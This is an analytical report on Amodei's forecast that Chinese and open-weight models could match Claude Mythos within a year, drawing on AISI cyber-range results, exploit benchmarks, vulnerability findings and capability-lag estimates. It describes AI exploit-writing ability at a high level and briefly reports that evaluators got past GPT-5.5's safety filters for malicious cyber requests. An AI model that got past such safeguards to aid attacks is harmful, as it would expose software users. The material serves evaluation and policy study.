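# Dario Amodei's forecast that open-source and Chinese developers could match Claude Mythos within six to twelve months

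## What Amodei said in April 2026 and how it can be checked

In April 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude AI models, told the Financial Times that open-source models and Chinese developers would probably be able to match the abilities of Claude Mythos within six to twelve months. Mythos was then Anthropic's strongest model. Anthropic had announced it that same month but was withholding it from the public because of its skill at finding flaws in software and writing code to attack them. The forecast was also an estimate of how long only a few organizations would have that skill. Six to twelve months from the interview is about mid-October 2026 to mid-April 2027, so the forecast period has not ended as of early December 2026.

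### Anthropic, Mythos and open weights

Amodei was vice-president of research at OpenAI, where he helped develop the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, he left at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic with several former colleagues in January 2021. Anthropic had withheld a finished model before Mythos. When he spoke at the Council, Amodei recalled that the company had held back its first version of Claude for roughly six months, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, because it was unsure how safe the technology was.

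Anthropic sells Claude as a closed model. Customers send requests to a service that the company controls and never get a copy of the model. Other developers publish their models' weights, or parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts and that make up the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own machines and train it further, including to stop it from refusing dangerous requests. The developer cannot see what people do with it or take it back. Newspapers usually call such models "open-source", as the accounts of Amodei's forecast do, although open source in the strict sense also requires the training code and data.

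Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, introduced Claude Mythos Preview as a general-purpose model that could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use, and an exploit is working code that uses it, for instance to take control of the machine. The company said the model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including one that had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years. The UK government's AI Security Institute also tested the model. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* called it a step up over earlier frontier models, meaning the most capable ones at the time.

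Anthropic said that it had no plans to make Mythos Preview generally available. Through Project Glasswing it gave the model to eleven named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had comparable tools. On 2 June it added about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Anthropic treated this head start as temporary, warning in its April announcement that it would "not be long" before such abilities spread, possibly to people with no commitment to using them safely. Amodei forecast that open-source and Chinese developers could match the model within six to twelve months.

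### The April forecast

The interview appeared in mid-April, by the 17th at the latest. In Lapshin and Kotova's summary for the business news site Oninvest, Amodei "suspects" that open-source models and Chinese developers will be able to replicate the capabilities of Mythos within six to twelve months. The summary is a paraphrase, and its English text is an AI translation checked by an editor, so readers cannot tell from it which words Amodei used.

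The translation drifts elsewhere in the same article. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei declares "there is no end to the rainbow" for AI scaling* quotes Amodei directly on the "big blob of compute", his phrase for the idea that more computing power keeps producing better models. Oninvest renders the phrase as "Big Computing Coma". It also places America's Gilded Age in the 1970s and 1980s, a century late. The translation kept the sense of the interview better than the wording, and it could also have introduced a wrong figure. The range of six to twelve months looks reliable, though, because Amodei gave the same range for Chinese models in English less than three weeks later.

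The paraphrased forecast includes a hedge ("suspects") but no probability, so its failure by April 2027 would count against Amodei's judgement less than the failure of a flat prediction would. It concerns what others will be *able* to do, which is a lower bar than what they will release. The phrase "within six to twelve months" also leaves unclear how to judge an early match. If someone had matched Mythos in July 2026, the range would have been wrong, but the warning behind it would have been more than justified. The natural reading is that twelve months is the limit and six months is the earliest point at which Amodei thought a match likely.

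Amodei knew how Anthropic had built Mythos and what it had cost, but he could only guess about unreleased models in Chinese laboratories. He also had an interest in the answer because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Lapshin and Kotova cite the Financial Times' remark that critics in Silicon Valley see his principles as lining up with the company's commercial interests. This doesn't make the forecast wrong, but it is a reason to test it against other people's measurements.

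### Two restatements in May

On 5 May Amodei appeared in New York with Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorganChase. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Jamie Dimon and Dario Amodei sidestep question*, reported that Amodei "would guess" the other AI labs were about one to three months behind Anthropic, and that Chinese models were "maybe six to 12 months behind". American Banker's *Mythos is 'very high risk'* gives the same range for China but about three months for the other companies. In both accounts Amodei said the world had roughly that long to fix the vulnerabilities Mythos had found. Neither account includes an estimate from him of how far behind open-source models were.

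In April, Amodei predicted that other developers would match Mythos by a certain time. In May, he described how far behind they were at that point, and that description could be correct even if no one ever matched Mythos. If the best Chinese model of May 2026 was about as good as the best American model of the previous autumn, his May statement was correct, but the April forecast was still undecided.

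Assume that followers trail the leader by a constant *L* months. If Anthropic reached the Mythos level at time *t*₀, the followers reach it at *t*₀ + *L*, so the date depends on when Anthropic had the model, not on when Amodei spoke. By 5 May, four weeks after Mythos was announced, a lag of six to twelve months counted from the announcement left about five to eleven months for repairs. Counting from when Anthropic finished training the model leaves even less. Amodei's "roughly that amount of time" was therefore somewhat too long.

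The lag *L* may also change. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), a report by Anthropic's own researchers, calls the model's skill at writing exploits a step change over earlier frontier models. Any lag that Amodei could observe in May came from older, weaker models that Chinese developers had already had time to match. Developers might need longer than usual to match Mythos if it was a bigger jump, or less time if its strength came from methods they could work out quickly once they knew the result was possible.

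The same report, dated 22 May, has the only version of the forecast in Anthropic's own published words: Mythos-level models would "become widely available in the next 6-12 months". Unlike the Oninvest paraphrase, this is first-hand, but the claim has changed again. It mentions neither China nor open weights, and Anthropic could fulfil it by itself. Less than three weeks later, Anthropic released a Mythos-class model, Claude Fable 5, to the public, which comes close to fulfilling the forecast as literally worded, and ahead of schedule. Cheng and colleagues probably had something else in mind, since their next sentence is about exploit-writing coming to need far less expertise. Fable's release does not spread that skill, because a weaker Claude model answers when Fable's filters flag a request about cybersecurity.

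### What would count as a match

Replicating "Mythos capabilities" could mean matching the model at attacking software or at everything. Anthropic's documents support both readings. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, write that the model does well "across the board" but is "strikingly capable at computer security tasks". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical document that accompanied the announcement, presents Mythos as the company's most capable model, with large gains on many benchmarks. The Glasswing announcement attributes the model's cyber skill to its general strength in coding and reasoning. If that is right, cyber skill and general ability should improve together.

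A developer might train a model heavily on security problems so that it writes exploits as well as Mythos but trails it on other tasks. Another model might match Mythos's average score across many benchmarks but still fail to carry out an attack from start to finish. The April forecast is better read as being about cyber capability, because in Oninvest's account it directly follows the description of Glasswing and its aim of fixing flaws in advance, and because Amodei used the same figures in May as a deadline for repairs. General scores are still useful as indirect evidence, since more people measure them and for more models.

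Finding a vulnerability and turning it into a working attack are separate skills, and the second is usually harder. According to Cheng and colleagues, Anthropic was most concerned that Mythos could do the second, by building the components of an attack from a flaw and joining them into a complete chain. An open model that finds the same bugs as Mythos but cannot exploit them would therefore match it only in the skill that concerned Anthropic less.

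In April nobody could have properly measured the more worrying half, the ability to write exploits. Cheng and colleagues say that when Anthropic released Mythos Preview to its partners, no public exploit benchmark was hard enough to capture what it could do. Two appeared over the following weeks. ExploitBench tests models on 41 vulnerabilities, all since repaired, in V8, the engine that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser, and programs score the results without a human or AI judge. ExploitGym has 898 repaired vulnerabilities from V8, the Linux kernel and many other projects, and requires an exploit that runs unauthorised code on the target. Another model's scores on these benchmarks can be compared with those of Mythos if the test conditions are the same. The ExploitGym trials gave each model two hours, and ExploitBench allows 300 turns. The software around a model also matters. Apart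 from Mythos, the only entry to reach ExploitBench's top tier used a proprietary set-up. If a Chinese model matched Mythos's score with a bigger budget or better tooling, the score would overstate how well the model compares.

The forecast names "open-source models and Chinese developers," two groups that overlap. A Chinese model with published weights belongs to both, while a Chinese model available only through its maker's service belongs to one, as does an open-weight model from Europe or the United States. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, belongs to both. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), it rattled Silicon Valley in July by approaching the American frontier. If a successor to K3 reached the Mythos level, the forecast would come true for both groups at once. If a closed Chinese model got there first, the forecast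 would come true for Chinese developers but not yet for open-source models.

A closed Chinese model at the Mythos level would be available only to its developer, the customers it chose to serve, and perhaps the Chinese state, and the developer could still filter requests and close accounts. If the weights were published, anyone with enough hardware could have permanent access to the model. The first model of either kind would matter to someone worried about a rival state, but the release of weights matters most if the concern is criminals extorting hospitals, one of the examples Amodei gave on 5 May.

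A developer might also match Mythos in secret. Anthropic's own model existed before outsiders knew of it, and a Chinese company, or its government, could have the same reasons for silence. The forecast as reported would then be true, since it is about being able to replicate Mythos, but no outside test could show it. Public evidence can therefore confirm the forecast by April 2027 but cannot quite refute it. It can refute only the narrower claim that such a model would be available by then.

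The reading closest to the danger Amodei described is that, by mid-April 2027, anyone will be able to download an open-weight model that writes exploits as well as Mythos Preview under the same conditions. A reading that would be much easier to satisfy is that a Chinese model, offered in any form, will match Mythos Preview's score on general benchmarks.

### When the window opens and closes

The forecast's dates depend on when the count begins, and several starting points are defensible. The interview is the natural choice for a forecast, since people who say "within six months" normally mean from now. The announcement of 7 April suits a comparison of public releases. In October 2026, Amodei gave an earlier starting point in a post defending Anthropic's safety record. According to Constantin's account of the post in *I take responsibility* (2026), the company had held Mythos back for four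 months. *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026), on the Chinese news portal ifeng (凤凰网), reports that Anthropic finished training a Mythos-level model in February and opened one to the public in June.

| Count starts from | Six months | Twelve months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| End of training, February 2026 | August 2026 | February 2027 |
| Announcement, 7 April | 7 October 2026 | 7 April 2027 |
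| Interview, about 17 April | 17 October 2026 | 17 April 2027 |
| Remarks beside Dimon, 5 May | 5 November 2026 | 5 May 2027 |
| Anthropic's written version, 22 May | 22 November 2026 | 22 May 2027 |

Choosing between the announcement and the interview as the starting point moves the window by only ten days, which is less than the vagueness of the forecast. The February date matters more. It is the right starting point for measuring how far behind the followers are in building such models, because a laboratory has the ability from the day it has the model, even if it announces the model later. The same rule should apply to the followers, but their training dates are mostly private. Measuring from Anthropic's training to a Chinese company's public release overstates the lag. Comparing public release dates is usually the fairest method available to outsiders, although Anthropic deliberately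 delayed this release.

By 5 December 2026 about seven and a half months have passed since the interview. All five windows are open, and none has closed.

### Why matching Mythos Preview is not catching up

The forecast is about the model that existed in April, and Anthropic has released newer versions three times since. On 9 June it released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. *Behold Mythos! Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* describes them as updates of Mythos Preview that differ from each other only in their safeguards. Fable 5 was for general use, and *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) reported that it was the first model of its tier available to ordinary customers. Mythos 5, with some of the safeguards lifted, went to vetted users. On 12 June the US government barred everyone but American nationals from using either model,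 and Anthropic switched both off for all customers. Nobody could have done this to a model whose weights had already been widely downloaded. General access returned on 1 July. Anthropic released versions 5.1 of both models on 1 September and versions 5.2 on 9 November.

Anthropic's cheaper models also improved. Claude Opus 5, from the line that used to be the company's best, is better than Fable 5 at many tasks and costs less to run, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. General ability that looked exceptional in the spring was available in an ordinary product within the year.

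A Chinese or open-weight model that equalled Mythos Preview in December 2026 would confirm Amodei's forecast but would still be about eight months behind Anthropic, with three newer versions of Mythos ahead of it. At a constant lag of six to twelve months, its makers would match Mythos 5.2 between May and November 2027, by which time Anthropic would presumably have something better. The forecast can therefore come true without the gap narrowing. Evidence that China is "catching up" would have to show that each new American model takes less time to match than the one before.

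The security of existing software depends on the fixed level, that of Mythos Preview. If an attacker has an equivalent model, a hospital running a program with a flaw is equally exposed whether Anthropic's newest model is one generation ahead or four, unless someone has used the newer models to find the flaw and the hospital has installed the repair.

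## What Mythos Preview could do

The best independent measurements of Mythos Preview come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which has run the same tests on many models, so a rival model's scores can be compared with those of Mythos. Anthropic's own findings are more dramatic but harder to check, and in the spring security researchers argued over whether much cheaper models could have produced them.

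### Short tasks and whole attacks

AISI uses two kinds of test. In a capture-the-flag task, the model has to break into a small, self-contained system and retrieve a hidden "flag", which proves that the break-in worked. AISI has 95 of these tasks in four tiers, from "technical non-expert" to "expert". It developed the advanced ones with the security companies Crystal Peak Security and Irregular, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes expert tasks as requiring about ten years' experience. No model could complete an expert task before April 2025, but a year later Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

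A real attack involves more than breaking into one small system, so AISI also builds cyber ranges, simulated networks that the model has to attack from start to finish. The range called The Last Ones imitates a company's network of about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts without any passwords and has to move through the network to a protected database and take the data out. The attack has 32 steps, which *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups into nine milestones, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

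Long attacks are hard because errors add up. A model that got each step right 95% of the time and could not retry would complete all 32 steps in fewer than one attempt in five. Models on the range can retry, so errors matter less, but a moderate gain in reliability can still let a model that never finished do so sometimes. In AISI's April tests, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 and never finished.

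Mythos failed on the second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on an industrial control system. It got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network, so the failure is weak evidence of how it would perform against industrial equipment.

AISI allowed each attempt up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Mythos was still improving when it reached that limit, so a higher limit would probably have raised its score.

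The ranges are easier than real networks because nobody is watching for intruders, much of the usual defensive software is missing, and the model isn't penalized for setting off alerts. The attacker also starts with a foothold inside the network. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, poorly defended company systems once it had such access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* calls for tests with active defenders.

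These gaps matter more for predicting damage than for comparing models, since every model faces the same undefended network. But the scoring doesn't penalize detectable activity, so a later model could match Mythos on The Last Ones while being much easier to detect.

### The stronger version that partners received

AISI later received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a version saved later in development. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. Ten attempts give only a rough estimate. If the two versions were equally good, a gap at least as wide as the one on The Last Ones (3 completions for the earlier version, 6 for the newer) would still occur by chance more than a third of the time. The first completions of Cooling Tower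 make a real improvement more likely.

*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, calls the weaker version an "early" internal checkpoint and the stronger one the "April" version, which Anthropic gave to its Glasswing partners on 7 April. The widely reported 3 out of 10 on The Last Ones came from the early checkpoint, so it understates what the model Anthropic was withholding could do. To match the model Amodei was talking about, a Chinese or open-weight model would need to finish The Last Ones about six times in ten and sometimes complete Cooling Tower as well.

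Short tasks no longer distinguish the best models from one another. AISI estimates how long an expert would need for each of its tasks, then calculates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026, every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview exceeded both trends, but the margin is uncertain because AISI has only six tasks that would take an expert more than eight hours, and Mythos solved all six on every attempt, even with a small budget of 2.5 million tokens. Another developer's model could do the same and still be well behind Mythos, because the tasks are not hard enough to show the difference.

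### Anthropic's findings and what outsiders confirmed

Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic gave Mythos the source code of real programs, asked it to find a vulnerability, and left it to work alone. It found the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, which would let an attacker crash a machine remotely, and a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many video services rely on. It also found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, and wrote an exploit for it that gave full control of a server.

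The age of the flaws drew so much attention because people and automated tools had examined all three programs for years. But an old flaw is not necessarily dangerous, and Carlini and colleagues thought the one in FFmpeg would be hard to exploit. Mythos found the OpenBSD flaw during a thousand runs, which cost just under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. It also found a serious flaw in software that keeps cloud customers' systems apart, but could not produce a working exploit for it.

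Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 found a set of flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs web pages' code, but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos, the model produced working exploits 181 times.

The second figure, from Firefox's maker Mozilla, is a count of separate flaws. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, quotes Mozilla's statement that Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities found with an early version of Mythos. An earlier search with Opus 4.6 had led to 22 fixes. Mozilla was working with Anthropic, but it also had to examine and fix the flaws, which makes its count better evidence than a model developer's. The two searches may have differed in length or expense, so the counts do not show that Mythos was twelve times as good. The Next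 Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* reports that Mozilla also said it had seen no bug that an elite human researcher could not have found. The number of flaws found in a short time was new.

Outsiders could not check Anthropic's larger claim that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities. Over 99% of them were still unpatched when Carlini and colleagues wrote, so publishing the details would have helped attackers. As partial evidence, Anthropic had contractors review 198 of the reports, and they agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases. Anthropic also published cryptographic fingerprints of some unreleased findings. These let anyone confirm later that it had those findings in April, but they don't show that the rest of the thousands are real.

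The best-known disappointment came from curl, a data-transfer program with more than twenty billion installations. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, curl's lead developer, Stenberg (2026), described a scan that someone with access to Mythos ran for the project. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg's team accepted one, of low severity, and judged three others to be false alarms and the last an ordinary bug. Stenberg called the hype around the model "primarily marketing" and saw no evidence that it found more advanced problems than earlier tools had.

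Curl was an unusually hard target. Other AI tools had already prompted two to three hundred repairs there over the previous eight to ten months, so the easier flaws were gone. But flaws remained, and Stenberg received reports of more suspected ones while he was still drafting his post. In early November 2026, Anthropic's scanning service for open-source projects reported another 45 vulnerabilities in curl, using a model the company did not name. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team accepted five, all of low severity. By then the team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in curl that year. A single scan with Mythos had evidently missed some flaws, and it did no better than other tools had on the same code.

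The evidence on exploits is stronger because university researchers designed the tests. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos gained the ability to run arbitrary code with 21 of the 41 flaws in ExploitBench. Only one other entry did so, with 2 flaws. One of Mythos's exploits used an approach that Seunghyun Lee, one of the benchmark's designers, had discussed with another expert and that both had dismissed as too complex.

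On ExploitGym, Mythos succeeded using the intended flaw in 157 of 898 tasks, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6. The designers told Epoch AI that only 60–70% of the benchmark's intended flaws could lead to a full exploit, so Mythos solved about 27% of the solvable tasks. The testers had switched off some standard defences. Anthropic tested its own models on both benchmarks, although ExploitBench's designers checked the results and transcripts.

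### Epoch AI's review of the evidence

In June Epoch AI compiled the public evidence on whether Anthropic had exaggerated, and reached different answers for writing exploits and for finding flaws.

To measure exploit ability, it combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into a single score, using a version of the method behind its general index of AI ability. The April version of Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend that the best models had followed since early 2025, with a wide 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. Much of the jump came from ExploitBench, ExploitGym, AISI's ranges and SCONE-bench, Anthropic's test of stealing simulated money from programs on a blockchain.

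A developer that had kept to the old frontier trend would have reached the level of Mythos seven months after April, in about November 2026. One that normally ran six months behind the trend would have needed about thirteen months, until May 2027, which is just outside Amodei's forecast period. That developer would match Mythos in time only if progress sped up or the true jump was smaller than Epoch's central estimate of seven months. If the jump was three months, the low end of Epoch's interval, the same developer would match Mythos in January 2027.

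Epoch was less sure that Mythos was a large advance in finding flaws, because no public benchmark of that skill was hard enough to show one. It looked instead at how many serious vulnerabilities appeared in public records for 21 notable organisations. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above in May. Several of Anthropic's partners praised the model. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said frontier models, including OpenAI's, had done the equivalent of a year's testing in under three weeks.

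But Anthropic's offer of up to $100 million in free use of its models could explain much of the rise, since a search on that scale would have found many flaws even with an older model. Epoch did not treat the partners as neutral because they were receiving that free use. Curl's experience suggested the opposite. Epoch concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos's advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious. This saves human reviewers a great deal of time, and their time is often what limits such work.

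Tests by security companies also gave mixed results. XBOW (2026), which had early access, found Mythos "runaway powerful" in some areas and only a modest advance in others. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* covers one kind of web application flaw, in which a site fails to check whether a user is allowed to see a particular record. Mythos ranked 15th of 17 set-ups by the share of known flaws it found. An open-weight model found a larger share and raised fewer false alarms. Semgrep could run Mythos only inside Anthropic's own security product, so it did not test the bare model, but the result still suggests that Mythos is not the best at every security task.

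### Whether weaker models could find the same flaws

Amodei's forecast would have been out of date when he made it if small, free models could already do what Mythos did. Stanislav Fort argued something close to this within days of the announcement. Fort is chief scientist of AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding and repairing software flaws, so he has a commercial interest in the answer. For *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, he took two of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased, cut out the relevant code and gave it to eight models, most of them small and open-weight. All eight spotted the FreeBSD flaw. Only one fully explained the subtler OpenBSD flaw, and another called that code secure.

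But picking out the right few lines is most of the work. FreeBSD's core alone has about 35,000 files, and someone searching it does not know which files contain a flaw, or whether any do. Fort's instructions also gave hints. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, written by a penetration tester, points out that the instructions for the OpenBSD flaw named the calculation the model should think about.

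After a reader of his article asked how the models would handle the repaired code, Fort ran six of them three times each on both versions of the FreeBSD code. All six found the flaw in the original every time, but only OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120b also cleared the repaired version every time. Three models reported a flaw in the repaired code in every run. A model that flags all code as vulnerable would get a perfect score on the first test, so the eight-out-of-eight result is much weaker evidence than it looks. Across 35,000 files, a scanner that wrongly flagged one in a hundred would raise about 350 false alarms.

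Fort's second experiment was more persuasive. *System Over Model* describes a simple program that feeds a codebase to a cheap model one file at a time and then has the model re-examine its own findings. Three open-weight models were each given the whole 1,653-line file in three runs. One found the FreeBSD flaw once, another found it twice, and the third found it every time. They mostly did not flag the repaired version. Fort then scanned all of FreeBSD's core with one of OpenAI's cheapest models. Hundreds of findings survived the automatic checks. His team examined the 30 to 40 that looked best and found several real bugs, including one that had apparently been there for 26 years. The experiments cost less than $100 in total.

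So cheap models can find real, old flaws in important software if the search is well organised and people check the results. But Fort had tailored his instructions to the type of flaw he was looking for, and he did not claim to have found the OpenBSD flaw this way.

Other companies got different results with different set-ups. For *Needles and haystacks*, Semgrep tested five models eight times each, including Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and two Chinese models. Each received the right file and a plain request to find the vulnerability. None identified the FreeBSD or OpenBSD flaw, according to the penetration tester's essay. But in Vidoc Security's *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models*, Opus 4.6 reproduced both, and GPT-5.4 reproduced the FreeBSD one. Both models only partly worked out the FFmpeg flaw. Opus 4.6's opposite results on the same two flaws suggest that instructions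 and tools can matter as much as the choice of model.

*Will It Mythos?* (2026), an experiment published on a software developer's personal blog, offers the clearest comparison between recognising a flaw and finding it. The developer tested models on nine flaws that Anthropic credited to Mythos, using the code from before the flaws were fixed. Several models recognised all nine when told exactly where to look and what to look for. When given only the file to examine, the best models that completed all nine cases found four. Google's small open-weight Gemma 4 tied with GPT-5.5 at four, though it had a few extra tries because the software running it kept crashing.

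The blogger ran each case once per model and warned that the result was "not proof of anything". The choice of flaws also favours Mythos, because the list includes only flaws it found and leaves out any that it missed but another model could have found. Mythos may also have needed more than one try for some of them, since the OpenBSD search took a thousand runs. With equal numbers of attempts, the gap would probably be smaller. Even so, four out of nine is well short of all nine, and it shows how much the models in Fort's first experiment were helped by being pointed at the right lines.

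None of these experiments had a weaker model build a working exploit. Fort asked his models how an attack on FreeBSD might proceed, and some gave plausible answers, but he did not test whether any would work. He also accepted that the inventive part of exploit-writing is where "Mythos-class capability genuinely separates". The sceptics have a good case that other models could already find many of the flaws in April, but other developers still had to catch up in turning flaws into attacks.

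### How close GPT-5.5 came

OpenAI came close to the early checkpoint within weeks. AISI reported that GPT-5.5 had finished The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for Mythos. On the expert tasks, GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% and Mythos 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error, though AISI had given Mythos 73% in its April post. In a later round, GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

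*How good is Mythos?*, a sceptical essay, concluded from such results that the two models were tied. It also said that Mythos scored almost exactly what the existing trend predicted on a Microsoft security test. That test measures a defensive skill, writing rules for detecting attacks, and Epoch's data show that the score came from the early checkpoint. The April version was clearly ahead of GPT-5.5 on every test hard enough to tell them apart.

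| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview, early | Mythos Preview, April version | GPT-5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Last Ones, completed | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10, later 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower, completed | 0 | 0 | 3 of 10 | 0 |
| ExploitBench, full code execution | 0 of 41 | not reported | 21 of 41 | 1 or 2 of 41 |

On 5 May Amodei guessed that other American laboratories were one to three months behind Anthropic. Measured against the early checkpoint, OpenAI was at most about a month behind. On Epoch's combined score, GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead of the old trend and the April version of Mythos about seven, a gap of four or five months at the old pace. The margins of error are wide enough to include Amodei's range. His guess was reasonable, though perhaps a little short for exploit-writing, where Mythos was furthest ahead.

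When Anthropic announced Mythos, it said another developer would need six to eighteen months to release a model with similar cyber abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers*. OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which was similar on most tests but not on exploits, in under a month. OpenAI must have been well advanced with GPT-5.5 before Mythos became public, and Anthropic couldn't see that work. Anthropic knew as little about unreleased Chinese models, so Amodei's later forecast of six to twelve months could also be too long.

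GPT-5.5 also reached the public sooner. Anyone could use it through ChatGPT, with filters meant to block harmful requests, while Mythos Preview stayed with selected partners. AISI's researchers took six hours to develop a method that got past the filters on every malicious cyber request they tried. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from confirming that the final version worked.

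## How far behind Chinese and open models are in general ability

Estimates of how far Chinese and open-weight models trailed the best American ones in 2026 range from under two months to about eight. Most of the spread comes from the choice of benchmarks, trailing models and dates to compare. Even an agreed lag would not settle Amodei's forecast, which was about how long followers would take to match one model, Claude Mythos.

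### How test scores become months

To express a lag in months, an evaluator combines many benchmarks into one score per model and plots the leaders' scores by release date. The lag is the time from when the leaders passed a given score to when a follower reached it.

A plain average of benchmark scores is misleading because developers test their models on different benchmarks, and 60% on a hard benchmark is a better result than 60% on an easy one. Evaluators therefore use item response theory, a method from education for comparing students who sat different exams. The method assigns each model a number for ability and each task a number for difficulty, and assumes that the chance of success depends on the difference between the two. Software then finds the numbers that best fit all the results at once.

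The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models, uses the simplest version. In its evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) calculates the chance that a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ as 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ)), which is 50% when ability equals difficulty. It reports abilities on a scale like chess ratings, where a 200-point increase multiplies the odds of success by about three and a 400-point increase by about ten.

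The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A model that solves a task 20% of the time has odds of 0.25. A model 400 points higher has odds of 2.5, so it solves the task about 71% of the time. But if the weaker model succeeds 90% of the time, the same 400 points raise the success rate only to about 99%, so a small difference between two high scores can reflect a large difference in ability.

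Epoch AI's general index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), uses a slightly richer version in which each benchmark has a slope as well as a difficulty. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) set out this version, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score as 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))), where C is the model's ECI, D the benchmark's difficulty and α its slope. Epoch's example is two equally difficult benchmarks. When a model's ECI rises from 140 to 150, its expected score goes from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, which has a shallow slope, and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, which has a steep one.

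Epoch AI set the scale arbitrarily by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and other models are scored relative to those two. Epoch finds that the best models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024.

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026, illustrates the last step. Its ECI is 157.3. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, released on 5 February, scored 156.2, and GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March, scored 158.6, so the American frontier passed K3's level between those dates. The lag is 5.3 months counting from GPT-5.3 Codex and 4.4 months counting from GPT-5.4 Pro. A straight line through the frontier models' scores reaches 157.3 around 10 February, which gives a lag of 5.1 months.

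In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) prefers the straight line because it reflects the longer trend, but also reports the other figures because a line can hide a real break in the trend. K3's score is also uncertain. Epoch's 90% interval runs from 154.7 to 159.7, which on the same line gives a lag of about seven months at the low end and about three at the high end.

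### CAISI's eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro

On 1 May 2026, two weeks after Amodei's interview, CAISI reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed the American frontier by about eight months. DeepSeek had released the open-weight model in late April, and CAISI called it the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated. The model scored 800 on CAISI's scale, compared with 999 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 1260 for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over DeepSeek V4 means that its odds of solving a typical task were about 14 times better.

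CAISI used nine benchmarks from five fields: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. DeepSeek V4 did nearly as well as the American models on the familiar ones. It beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests and came within a point of it on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. On the other three it fell far behind:

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
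| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set (abstract puzzles) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cybersecurity) | 32% | 46% | 71% |

CAISI gave each of the five fields equal weight. Abstract reasoning and cybersecurity had only one benchmark each, so each of those benchmarks counted for a fifth of the total, while PortBench counted for a tenth. Those three tests, where DeepSeek V4 did worst, therefore made up half the total weight, and the three mathematics tests, where it did best, made up a fifth.

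On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, the same model was level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. On CAISI's benchmarks, it was level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

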